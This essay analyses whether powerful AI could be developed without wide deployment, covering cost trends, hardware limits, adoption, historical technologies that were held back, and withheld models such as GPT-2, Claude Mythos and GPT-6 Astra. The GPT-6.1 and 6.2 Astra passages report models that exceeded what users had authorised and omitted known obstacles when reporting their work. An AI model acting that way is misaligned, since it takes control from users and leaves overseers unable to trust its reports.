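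| Assumption | Equivalent human workers | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| A copy does an hour of human work in an hour | 290,000 | $0.50 |
| Long reasoning takes ten times as many tokens | 29,000 | $5 |
| The system makes 100 attempts at each task | 290 | $500 |
| Chips run at a quarter of their training efficiency | about 70 | $2,000 |

The same hardware could replace the workforce of a city or the staff of one office, depending on how much computation each task takes. So cost could still keep powerful AI out of wide use if the first system to pass the 95% mark does so by using huge amounts of computation on every task. That could easily happen, because a developer trying to reach the mark before its rivals has little reason to wait for a cheaper method.

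### How fast the price of a capability falls

Published estimates of how fast AI prices fall range from about 40% a year to 900-fold a year. They differ mainly because researchers hold different things constant.

The highest figures come from a 2025 study by Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, who tracked the price per token of models that reached a given test score. Prices fell between nine-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. But price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task, because a reasoning model with a low price per token can still cost more if it writes many more tokens.

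Gundlach and colleagues instead calculated the cost of running a whole test, and they included many more models. For the most cost-effective models between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of achieving a given score fell about 5-fold a year on graduate-level science questions and 12-fold on competition mathematics. Their estimate for software repairs was also about 5-fold, but they had too little data to rule out no fall at all. The rate also depended heavily on the level of performance. On the science questions, the cost of achieving scores in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, while the cost for the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold.

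Epoch AI has since published a broader estimate. Luke Emberson and David Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach each level of performance by changing the model, the amount of reasoning or the number of tokens. They found that the cost of reaching a given level had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, a figure that Epoch AI repeated in September 2026.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall. It combined thousands of posted prices with a measure of each model's capability to build a market-wide price index, like those statistical agencies use for computers. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year, with a plausible range of 10% to 59%. Almost all of the fall came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices, since sellers seldom cut the prices of existing models. The index didn't fall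 between January and July 2026, but it is uncertain enough that prices may have fallen or risen modestly.

Zhu's index covers both weak and strong models, but a buyer with a particular job needs only the cheapest system that can do it. Even so, the lowest price per token among models above a fixed level of capability fell only 37% to 57% a year in his data, depending on the level. He had too little data on token use to say whether the cost of a completed task rose or fell. Cost per task matters most in determining when a business can afford powerful AI, so the estimates of 5- to 13-fold are the better guide. But they come from tests, and a cheap model that matches an expensive one on a test may do worse on real work.

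### The dispute between Ord and Epoch AI

Ord argues that the newest capabilities may be getting more expensive even as older ones get cheaper. In METR's data, GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of equivalent human work on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 per hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 per hour at the limit of its ability, nearly three times as much as a human engineer. Across the models charted, those that could handle longer tasks tended to cost more per hour. Ord concludes that some of the progress in AI agents comes from spending more on each task, so practical use will fall further behind what is technically possible.

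He cautions that the chart covers few models and that METR's prices for OpenAI's reasoning models seem to have been estimates, which may have been several times too high. But Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern on their tests, where the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. They warn that access to the best systems could become concentrated among users with large budgets.

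In a related essay, Ord argued that the problem would persist because companies now improve their models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. This training helps largely by teaching the model to use longer reasoning, which makes every use more expensive.

Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agreed that these costs can be large at first but doubted that they last. Developers can reduce them by distilling large models into smaller ones, teaching models to reason more concisely and using better chips. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI puts the general trend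 at 5- to 10-fold a year.

Ord mostly describes the price of the best AI at any given time, while Epoch AI describes the price of a fixed level of ability, so both can be right. Powerful AI is defined as a fixed level of ability, so Epoch AI's trend determines how long its price stays high. Ord's argument is a good reason to expect a high price at the start, because a developer that spends heavily can pass the 95% mark before it is economical to do so.

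### How long a cost barrier lasts

If a system costs B times what buyers will pay, and its price falls by a factor of r each year, the barrier lasts log B ÷ log r years. The table shows how long that is for three values of B. A 20-fold fall would bring the $500 system in the earlier example down to $25, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought a 100,000-fold fall was necessary.

| Yearly fall in price | 20-fold barrier | 1,000-fold barrier | 100,000-fold barrier |
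|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (Zhu) | 5.9 years | 13.5 years | 22.6 years |
| 5-fold | 1.9 years | 4.3 years | 7.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1.3 years | 3.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 50-fold | 0.8 years | 1.8 years | 2.9 years |

If prices fall tenfold a year, a system that starts out a hundred times more expensive takes only two more years to become affordable. Price would be a lasting barrier only if it stopped falling while still too high. For instance, if a system started at $25,000 an hour and its price fell tenfold a year for two years and then levelled off, it would stay at $250 an hour. Some surgeons and patent lawyers might find that worth paying, but few other people would.

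Prices could stop falling for several reasons. Epoch AI suggests that below a certain size, a model may be too small for strong general ability, however well its developer trains it. Heavily compressed models also seem more brittle, and part of the measured fall in prices may only reflect how well they do on tests. Even so, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the performance of the leading models has so far become available on consumer hardware within a year.

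### Chips, memory and power

Even if powerful AI were affordable, there might not be enough hardware for everyone to use it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only a 46% chance that the world would build enough chips and power stations by 2043. They thought this would be easy if AI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion.

Memory can run out before computing power does. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so storing a model with 10¹² weights, at one byte per weight, takes at least 13 chips. Operators spread this cost by serving many users at once on the same chips. But each user's session also takes up memory, and longer reasoning takes up more. The long reasoning that makes a model more capable therefore reduces how many people the same chips can serve.

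Power could be the hardest limit to overcome. The training hardware in the earlier example is equivalent to about 58,000 H100s. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. The total is 81 megawatts, or 280 watts for each of the 290,000 copies. Replacing 100 million workers at that rate would take 28 gigawatts, roughly the output of 28 large nuclear reactors. If each worker's tasks took a thousand times as much computation, because the system reasoned at length and made 100 attempts, the total would be 28 terawatts, about eight times the world's current electricity output. Wide use would then be physically impossible at any price until the system became more efficient.

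The world's capacity to run AI agents is growing quickly, though. Jason Li of Epoch AI found that it grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. In October 2026, he and Lynette Bye wrote that the hardware now being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. These figures are for current agents, and powerful AI might need more computation per agent.

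While hardware is scarce, a developer must also choose between selling access to its system and using the system itself. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the effects of growing inference compute depend on whether companies use it to serve customers or to train further models. A company with 290 AI workers might gain more by assigning them all to AI research than by renting them out.

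### Why adoption can be slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would expect powerful AI to spread slowly even if it cost $5 an hour and anyone could buy it. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, explains the distinction using law firms. Building a better language model is invention, and turning it into a legal research tool is innovation. Diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider diffusion a distant goal for most generative AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that AI brings benefits and risks only when people deploy it, even if AI systems could improve themselves.

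Narayanan compares AI to the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little, because the rest of the factory stayed the same. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which took decades. A law firm that bills by the hour and trains its junior lawyers on routine documents may have to change both practices before AI is of much use.

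Many people can also use AI without using it for much of their work. Narayanan cites figures showing that 40% of US adults use generative AI, but that it assists with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures are for the chatbots of 2024, which could do much less unsupervised work than later agents, so they are better evidence of how use begins than of how much work AI does now.

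Whether deployment counts as wide can depend on whether it is measured by users or by hours of use. If 40% of adults already use a chatbot, its owner could switch the same website to powerful AI, and the public would be using it widely on the day of its release, provided the owner could afford to run it for them. Slow adoption would mainly limit how much of the economy's work the system does.

Use of powerful AI could grow quickly in percentage terms and still take a decade to become widespread. As a rough illustration, suppose AI starts with 2% of work hours and spreads along an S-shaped curve, with the ratio of AI-assisted to other hours doubling at regular intervals. AI would reach half of all hours in 5.6 years if the ratio doubled every year, or 11.2 years if it doubled every two years. These doubling times are assumptions.

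Another of Narayanan's arguments counts against the scenario. He thinks AI has taken most of what it can learn from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades on the road. If he's right, developers can't reach the 95% mark in a laboratory alone and would first need earlier versions to work in hospitals, offices and courts. By the time a system qualified as powerful AI, its predecessors would already be in wide use, and customers' staff, software and contracts would be ready for it.

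### AI that can do a whole job

Most evidence of slow adoption comes from tools that do part of a job. Someone has to decide which part, check the output and change everyone else's work to fit. An AI that can do the whole job needs less of this. Companies already know how to hire people who work remotely, and a law firm could email the AI a case file and a deadline, as it would a freelance lawyer, and get back a finished contract. Powerful AI could also do much of the adoption work itself, such as connecting old databases, writing safety documents and training staff.

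AI can also spread without every established company changing. If a new firm uses AI from the start to offer tax advice at a tenth of the usual price, customers can switch to it before older firms adapt. This was harder during electrification, because a new competitor had to build a factory.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, makes a related objection. She accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it continuous with earlier technologies. Slow uptake of partial tools tells us little about what will happen once a system can replace the person using them.

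This argument is strongest for work that people do alone on a computer and that is easy to check. It is weaker where the law requires a licensed person to take responsibility. A hospital can't let an AI prescribe drugs, however well it does on tests, until legislators allow it and insurers agree to cover its mistakes. If a job depends on something in the remaining 5% of cognitive domains, the employer still needs a person and has to divide the work between that person and the AI. So adoption would probably be quick in software and slow in medicine.

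### Delay or prevention

If the price of powerful AI takes 1.8 to 4.3 years to fall 1,000-fold and adoption then takes 5.6 to 11.2 years, it would be widely used across the economy about 7 to 16 years after it is first developed. Adding the two periods probably overestimates the total, since companies can prepare while the price is falling and those with the most valuable work will buy early. If prices fell only as fast as Zhu's index, the total would be 19 to 25 years.

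Late arrival alone would explain the skeptics' 20.4% if the average delay were 16 years. The upper end of the first range matches that delay, so high starting costs and slow adoption could together account for their whole estimate.

Cost would prevent wide use only if prices stopped falling while powerful AI was still more expensive than people, and stayed there even though sellers could profit greatly by lowering them and the cost of training a rival model was also falling. This could happen if powerful AI needed nearly as much computation as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attributed to the brain, because the limits on chips and electricity would then be very hard to get around. No comparable physical limit would keep adoption slow. Adoption could stay slow indefinitely in occupations where the law reserves the work for people, but to keep powerful AI out of most of the economy, governments would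 have to reserve most work this way and keep doing so as the AI became cheaper.

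## Has anyone built a valuable technology and then held it back?

Governments and companies have built several technologies, shown that they worked and then hardly used them, sometimes for decades. But most offered little to potential users or had good substitutes, and neither is likely to be true of powerful AI. So far, AI developers have held models back only for weeks or months, or have blocked only the most dangerous uses.

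### What AI Impacts found

AI Impacts, which ran the surveys of AI researchers described earlier, has a *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* that collects cases where someone had a large incentive to pursue a technology and didn't. The project concentrates on people who gave up something valuable because of harm to others. A drug company that dropped a profitable drug because strangers might misuse it would qualify, but not one that dropped a drug because it lost money.

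AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on three case studies by the group's researcher Jeffrey Heninger. One concerns geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the climate. Another concerns challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine quickly. The third is about countries that turned against nuclear power. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives a rough value for what people gave up in each case:

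| Technology | Value given up | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups oppose the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, accidents, and local opposition that grew into national movements |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for COVID-19 | Ethics boards get the blame for harm to volunteers but not for delay |

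If these estimates are roughly right, people can pass up enormous benefits for a long time. But the benefits of a cooler climate or an earlier vaccine are spread over the whole world, and those who could have acted would have collected only a small part of them. The owner of powerful AI could collect more by charging for it by the hour. Nuclear power is a better comparison because power stations sell what they produce, and only individual countries have held it back, not the world as a whole. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power.

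We can't tell from the list how often restraint succeeds, because AI Impacts didn't count the technologies that people were tempted by and went on to use. The list may also be missing cases, since a company that quietly shelves an invention leaves little for researchers to find.

Many of the entries are also about technologies that nobody finished. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) likewise argues for not building dangerous machines in the first place. Closer precedents for undeployed AI are technologies that someone built, or at least showed to work, before their use stopped or stayed rare. AI Impacts lists nuclear explosives for construction, biological weapons and human genetic engineering as plausible cases that it hasn't investigated. Supersonic airliners aren't on the list, but they are a useful example of a technology that cost too much.

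### Nuclear explosives for digging and drilling

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission started Project Plowshare to find civilian uses for nuclear explosions. Its engineers wanted to dig harbours and a second canal across Central America, and gas companies hoped to break up rock that held gas too tightly for ordinary wells. In 1962 a 104-kiloton test called Sedan moved about 12 million tons of earth in the Nevada desert and left a crater roughly 100 metres deep.

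Sedan also spread fallout across several states. A treaty the following year banned nuclear explosions that sent radioactive debris over a border, which made it very hard to dig a canal legally. Between 1967 and 1973 the Commission tried three underground blasts to release gas, but the gas came out radioactive and nobody sold it. The gas programme had cost about $82 million by 1974, and 25 years of production would have recovered at most 40% of that. Two of the three blasts were in Colorado, where voters later gave themselves a veto over any more. The US government ended the project in 1977.

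The Soviet Union carried on until 1988. It set off more than 100 civilian nuclear explosions, some to put out burning gas wells and others to hollow out storage caverns or survey deep rock. No country is known to have set one off in the 38 years since.

Public opposition and law both mattered, but nuclear explosives were also poor value for excavation and gas extraction. Ordinary excavation was safer, and hydraulic fracturing later released the same kind of gas without the radioactivity. Restraint was also easy to check, because only a few governments had nuclear explosives and seismometers could detect a blast from far away. AI, by contrast, has uses in almost every trade, and a company can run it in an ordinary-looking building without outsiders knowing what it is doing.

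### Supersonic airliners

Britain and France wanted a supersonic airliner for prestige and to support their aircraft industries. Their Concorde carried about 100 passengers at twice the speed of sound and was in service from 1976 to 2003. The Soviet Union's Tu-144 carried passengers for only seven months. Congress cancelled funding for an American rival in 1971, before anyone had finished a prototype.

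Airlines had taken options on more than 70 Concordes, but only British Airways and Air France ever flew them in regular service, with 14 aircraft between them. Fuel prices rose sharply in 1973, and a Boeing 747 could carry about four times as many people using much less fuel per passenger. Supersonic aircraft also make a loud boom along their whole route, so the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which left Concorde mainly with ocean crossings. In 2000 one crashed near Paris and killed 113 people. The two airlines retired the rest three years later.

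No airline has offered supersonic flights in the 23 years since. That may change, because in June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flights over land, and the American company Boom is developing a new airliner.

Concorde's owners offered it for sale and found few buyers, so it is a precedent for AI that works but costs too much, rather than for AI that is withheld. It shows that a technology can stay too expensive despite decades of engineering. But air resistance kept Concorde's fuel bill high, and no design at the time could avoid that, whereas a given AI capability keeps getting cheaper. Concorde also had a close substitute, since a cheaper flight could still get passengers to New York the same day.

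### Biological weapons

Armies wanted biological weapons because a small quantity could, in theory, infect a city. Japan spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War. The United States began its programme in 1943 and developed, tested and stockpiled biological weapons until President Nixon renounced them in November 1969.

Nixon gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. Germs take days to act, drift with the wind and can infect the army that releases them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A rich country also had good reason to discourage a weapon that poorer ones could afford. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, made the ban international but provided no inspectors.

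American restraint has lasted 57 years, but the Soviet Union signed the Convention and broke it almost immediately, secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed infected meat, and Russia didn't acknowledge the programme until 1992. Iraq also had a secret programme, and in the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to attack Tokyo with anthrax and failed.

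Of the four cases, germ weapons are the most like AI in how easily they can be copied and hidden. Germs reproduce themselves, and anyone with a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing. A laboratory that makes weapons can also look like one that makes vaccines. The cheating went on for about two decades, but even the states that cheated hardly used the weapons, because they weren't much use in a war. By contrast, a company or government that secretly broke a ban on using powerful AI could profit from the AI every day.

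### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting child can pass on. It became practical after 2012, when scientists showed that a molecular tool called CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place. In 2015 a Chinese team reported using CRISPR on human embryos that could not have developed into babies.

Some couples who carry serious inherited diseases would like to edit their embryos to avoid passing the disease on. Most of them could instead have a fertility clinic test several embryos and implant one without the disease. Editing can also cut the DNA in the wrong place or change only some of an embryo's cells. Many scientists and much of the public object to altering future people who can't consent. More than 70 countries prohibit the practice, and since 2015 Congress has stopped the US drug regulator from considering applications for trials.

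The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke this restraint in 2018, when he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third child was born the next year. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Nobody else is publicly known to have created a baby from an edited embryo in the eight years since, although several American start-ups said in 2025 that they were working on embryo editing.

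The law played a larger role here than in the other cases, and the restraint continued after He Jiankui broke it. His experiment didn't make embryo editing available to the public, because each additional child would still have needed willing parents, a skilled clinic and nine months of pregnancy, and any doctor involved would have risked prison. An AI developer that broke a similar restraint could serve millions of customers within days if it had enough hardware. If it published the model's weights, other companies could do the same.

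None of the four technologies has nearly as wide a range of uses as powerful AI would have. The closest entries on AI Impacts' list are nanotechnology and the "AI winters", periods when funders lost interest in AI, but nobody had a finished product to withhold in either case. So we have good historical evidence that people can leave a narrow technology unused, particularly when it has a substitute, but very little evidence about what they would do with a general one.

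### Five AI models that their developers held back

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

| Model | Held back from | Stated reason | Who had access | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | Fake news, spam and impersonation | OpenAI and a few research partners | Nearly nine months | OpenAI published the weights |
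| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Two months for most uses; eight months so far for the riskiest | Anthropic released a version with safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | By August 2026 | Skill at cyberattacks | OpenAI, then selected organisations | About a month | OpenAI put it on sale, with limits on cyber tasks |
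| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Exceeding its instructions; poor reporting of its work | OpenAI | Seven weeks until a replacement | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead |
| Unnamed mathematics model (OpenAI) | September 2026 | None in any detail | OpenAI | At least 12 weeks, to within a few days | Nothing yet |

In each case, a single company made the decision, which didn't depend on an agreement with a rival and which the company could have reversed alone. The US government did intervene once, limiting access to a later version of Mythos after Anthropic had already chosen to give that access.

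The table also includes only models that the public knows about, so it could be missing the longest case of restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic announced most of these models, and had something to gain from the attention.

None of the models clearly meets the definition of powerful AI. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available model in late November 2026, scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test that uses real freelance projects. The models are evidence of how companies behave when they have something better than their competitors' products, and the incentive to sell would be much larger for a system that could do nearly every desk job.

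### GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue a passage of text convincingly for a few paragraphs. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company published only a smaller version with 124 million weights, because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news or impersonate others online. Some researchers thought the danger was real, while others accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and complained that they couldn't study the full model.

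OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students had already trained a copy of similar size, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

This was a delay, as OpenAI had planned, but it introduced a method that both companies used again in 2026, releasing a model in stages and watching what people do with each stage. GPT-2 earned OpenAI nothing, but by 2026 holding a model back could mean losing large sales to a competitor.

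### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because the model was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. It had found thousands of "zero-days", flaws that a program's makers don't know about. Anthropic wrote in the system card, the document that reports the model's safety tests, that it decided against general release because of the large increase in the model's capabilities.

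Instead, Anthropic offered the model to people who defend important software, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar tool. The launch partners in *Claude Project Glasswing* included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for the work, and later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

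Anthropic never presented its restrictions on Mythos Preview as permanent. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the company as saying it didn't plan to make the model generally available but that its "eventual goal" was for users to deploy models of this class "at scale". The company first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. Willison thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off, although he didn't have access himself.

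Anthropic soon had the safeguards in place and released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 (the date comes from mythos.one, an unofficial site that tracks the models). Fable models have Mythos-level abilities but block or limit help with risky work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. On a test of scientific tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%, so most scientists would lose very little by using the public version.

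The most dangerous uses are still restricted. In late November 2026, only vetted security teams and life scientists could use Mythos 5.2. Anthropic now selects these users through an application process instead of a fixed list of partners, which will probably let in more of them over time. Eight months is the longest that any developer in the table has restricted a capability in 2026, and Anthropic has set no end date.

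The public version matters more for the scenario of powerful AI without wide deployment. A developer worried about one kind of misuse can block the dangerous requests and sell everything else instead of withholding the whole model. If the safeguards work well enough, powerful AI could be widely used with a few abilities locked, which would end the scenario even though the developer was still being careful.

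High costs may have made the restriction easier to accept. Mythos.one reports that leaked documents described the model as needing substantially more compute than Anthropic's earlier ones. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, while Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40.

The government intervened after Anthropic introduced Mythos 5, the successor to the preview. Anthropic told customers that the model was unavailable, apparently because of US export controls, and later restored access for some American organisations with the government's approval. So even when a company chooses to share a model with only a few partners, officials can reduce that number further.

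### GPT-6 Astra and its shelved successor

OpenAI was using GPT-6 Astra internally by 1 August 2026, when Willison (2026) wrote that the company had set an "internal version" to work on ten long-standing mathematical problems. OpenAI released the model to the public about a month later. According to *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper Standart, the company delayed the release while it strengthened its security and monitoring. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach "Critical", the highest level on its scale of cyber risk.

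The staged release was very short. OpenAI first gave access to a limited set of organisations and said that paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers would follow over the coming days (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). Business customers and subscribers on the $100 and $200 monthly plans began to get it one day after the launch (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). As with Fable, the public version had limits. Astra refuses to write working attacks on software flaws, and OpenAI planned to give vetted security specialists looser access through a programme called Daybreak.

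Its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, is a better example of a company giving up a finished product. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company wasn't satisfied with how well the model stayed within what users had authorised, or with how it reported its work to them. These faults would also have annoyed customers, so withholding the model wasn't purely a sacrifice for others.

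OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports heated competition for business customers and a release just days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A long delay would have been expensive for a company in that position, though none of this proves that competition decided the date.

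OpenAI doesn't seem to have fixed every problem before releasing GPT-6.2. In the system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the new model behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting" its work. Poor reporting was one of the two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. The quoted comparison is with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still be an improvement on the shelved model, but it is worse on this point than the model OpenAI was already selling.

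GPT-6.2 was stricter about cyberattacks. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that its limits made it less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. OpenAI also cut the price for outside developers by 20%. OpenAI may never release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public, but customers waited seven weeks for a model with much the same purpose.

### The model behind the mathematics manuscripts

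On 8 September 2026, five days after it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it had a better model. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof about the equations that describe how fluids move. The problem is one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize. Im (2026), in *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research*, reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem in parallel, using an internal model that OpenAI called "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". Two mathematicians who had been working on a related problem suspected that their unpublished ideas had influenced the result, which OpenAI denied.

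In October the company published more than 700 further manuscripts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that it is "working to responsibly release the model" but doesn't give a date or explain what that work involves. The model was still not public on 29 November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra had been released 12 days earlier, so it appears to be a different model.

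Running costs alone probably don't explain the wait. OpenAI says the average result took the same compute as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a service it already sells. That figure may make the model look more efficient than it is, because the company also says the model failed on thousands of other problems. Even so, many mathematicians would presumably pay to use the model for a few hours.

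This case most resembles the scenario. One company uses its best system intensively and releases the results to the public, but not the system. Outsiders can check a finished proof but can't test the model on their own problems, so they can't easily judge how capable it is. More than half of the main results had no computer-checked proof, and OpenAI had withdrawn three papers after experts found a significant error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted the company to also publish the problems its model couldn't solve.

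OpenAI has sometimes held back results too. On 26 October it announced that an unreleased model, possibly a different one, had solved part of another prize problem, about the equations behind particle physics. A committee of five outside physicists accepted the proof on 10 November, but Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that the 1,147-page written version remained unpublished, with no reason given. In early December OpenAI published six more papers. IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* attributes them to an unnamed internal model and reports that they have not yet been independently confirmed.

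*Getting Access*, a blog post hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, reports an unconfirmed rumour that a small group of American physicists is arranging preferential access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The post also describes academics who wouldn't discuss their ideas in front of company staff because they feared the companies would use better models to develop the ideas first. If that fear spreads, restricting a model could slow research by people without access to it.

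OpenAI's lead may not last long enough for it to gain much from waiting. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of the even more famous Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. There is also a precedent for a long but temporary wait. After its experimental model succeeded at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI said it didn't expect to release anything with such mathematical ability for several months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*. Three months is still within the normal range for a launch. Apart from OpenAI's stated intention to release the model, outsiders can't yet tell a slow launch from a decision to hold the model back.

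## Could companies and governments agree not to deploy?

Companies and governments could agree to keep powerful AI out of wide use, and they could check compliance fairly well, because nobody can sell a product to millions of people in secret. But a company that held back alone would give up a lot of money, and governments have shown little interest in making all companies hold back. Most detailed proposals for an international agreement would ban building such systems at all, which would lead to a different scenario from one where powerful AI is developed but not widely deployed.

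### Why a developer acting alone would deploy

A developer deciding whether to sell powerful AI has already paid to train it and can't recover that money by leaving the system idle. In the earlier example, the hardware can run 290,000 copies at 50 cents an hour each. If every copy did an hour of human work each hour, year-round, and customers paid $5 for each hour of work, the developer would make about $11 billion a year after paying for the hardware. Withholding the system for one year would therefore cost more than 20 times as much as a $500 million training run. If running each copy cost $2,000 an hour, the earlier high estimate, the developer would give up much less.

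Investors add to the pressure to deploy. People who buy into OpenAI at its $1.25 trillion valuation and want a 10% annual return need it to make $125 billion a year in profit if profits stay flat, or $75 billion at first if profits then grow by 4% a year forever. A company could earn some of this by using its best model privately, for example to design drugs or trade shares. But it would have to explain to shareholders why it wasn't also selling the model.

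Competition also pushes companies to deploy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) notes that Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has indicated that he is trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, because he believes it would happen even without him. The same reasoning applies to selling a finished system. If customers will soon get something equivalent from a competitor, a company that withholds its own loses the sales and prevents very little harm. Carlsmith's 80% estimate concerned the incentive to build advanced systems, and the incentive to sell one is probably stronger once the owner has paid for it.

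### A worked example with two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, each own a powerful AI and must decide whether to deploy it widely. The numbers in the table show how good each outcome is for each company, counting both profit and the risk of an accident.

| | B withholds | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A deploys | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

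Suppose two companies or governments, A and B, are each deciding whether to deploy a powerful AI. If B withholds, A gets a payoff of 4 by deploying and 3 by withholding. If B deploys, A gets 1 by deploying and 0 by withholding. So A does better by deploying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both deploy and get 1 each, although both would have preferred that they both withhold and get 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

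An agreement can change the result by adding a penalty for deploying. Deploying gains a company 1 point whatever the other company does, so the agreement holds if the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it is at least 1. With a penalty of 5, there must be at least a 20% chance that a violation is both detected and punished. If inspectors catch half of all violations but governments punish only a third of those, the chance is about 17%, and a company still gains on average by deploying.

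An agreement is also harder to enforce when the payoff from deploying alone is larger. Powerful AI might be worth so much to its only seller that deploying alone scores 10 instead of 4. A company that cheated while its rival withheld would then gain 7 points, so a penalty of 5 wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain. A fine is a particularly weak deterrent here because the company can pay it out of the profits.

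Companies can also keep withholding without any penalty if they think deploying alone is dangerous enough to be worth less than 3. Suppose they rate it at 2. A company that expects its rival to withhold will then withhold too, because 3 is better than 2, but one that expects its rival to deploy will still deploy, because 1 is better than 0. Each company therefore needs to see at least a 50% chance that the other will withhold. That threshold rises to 91% if deploying alone is worth 2.9, and falls to 25% if it is worth nothing. Convincing evidence of danger could partly replace inspectors, as long as each company knows that the other believes it.

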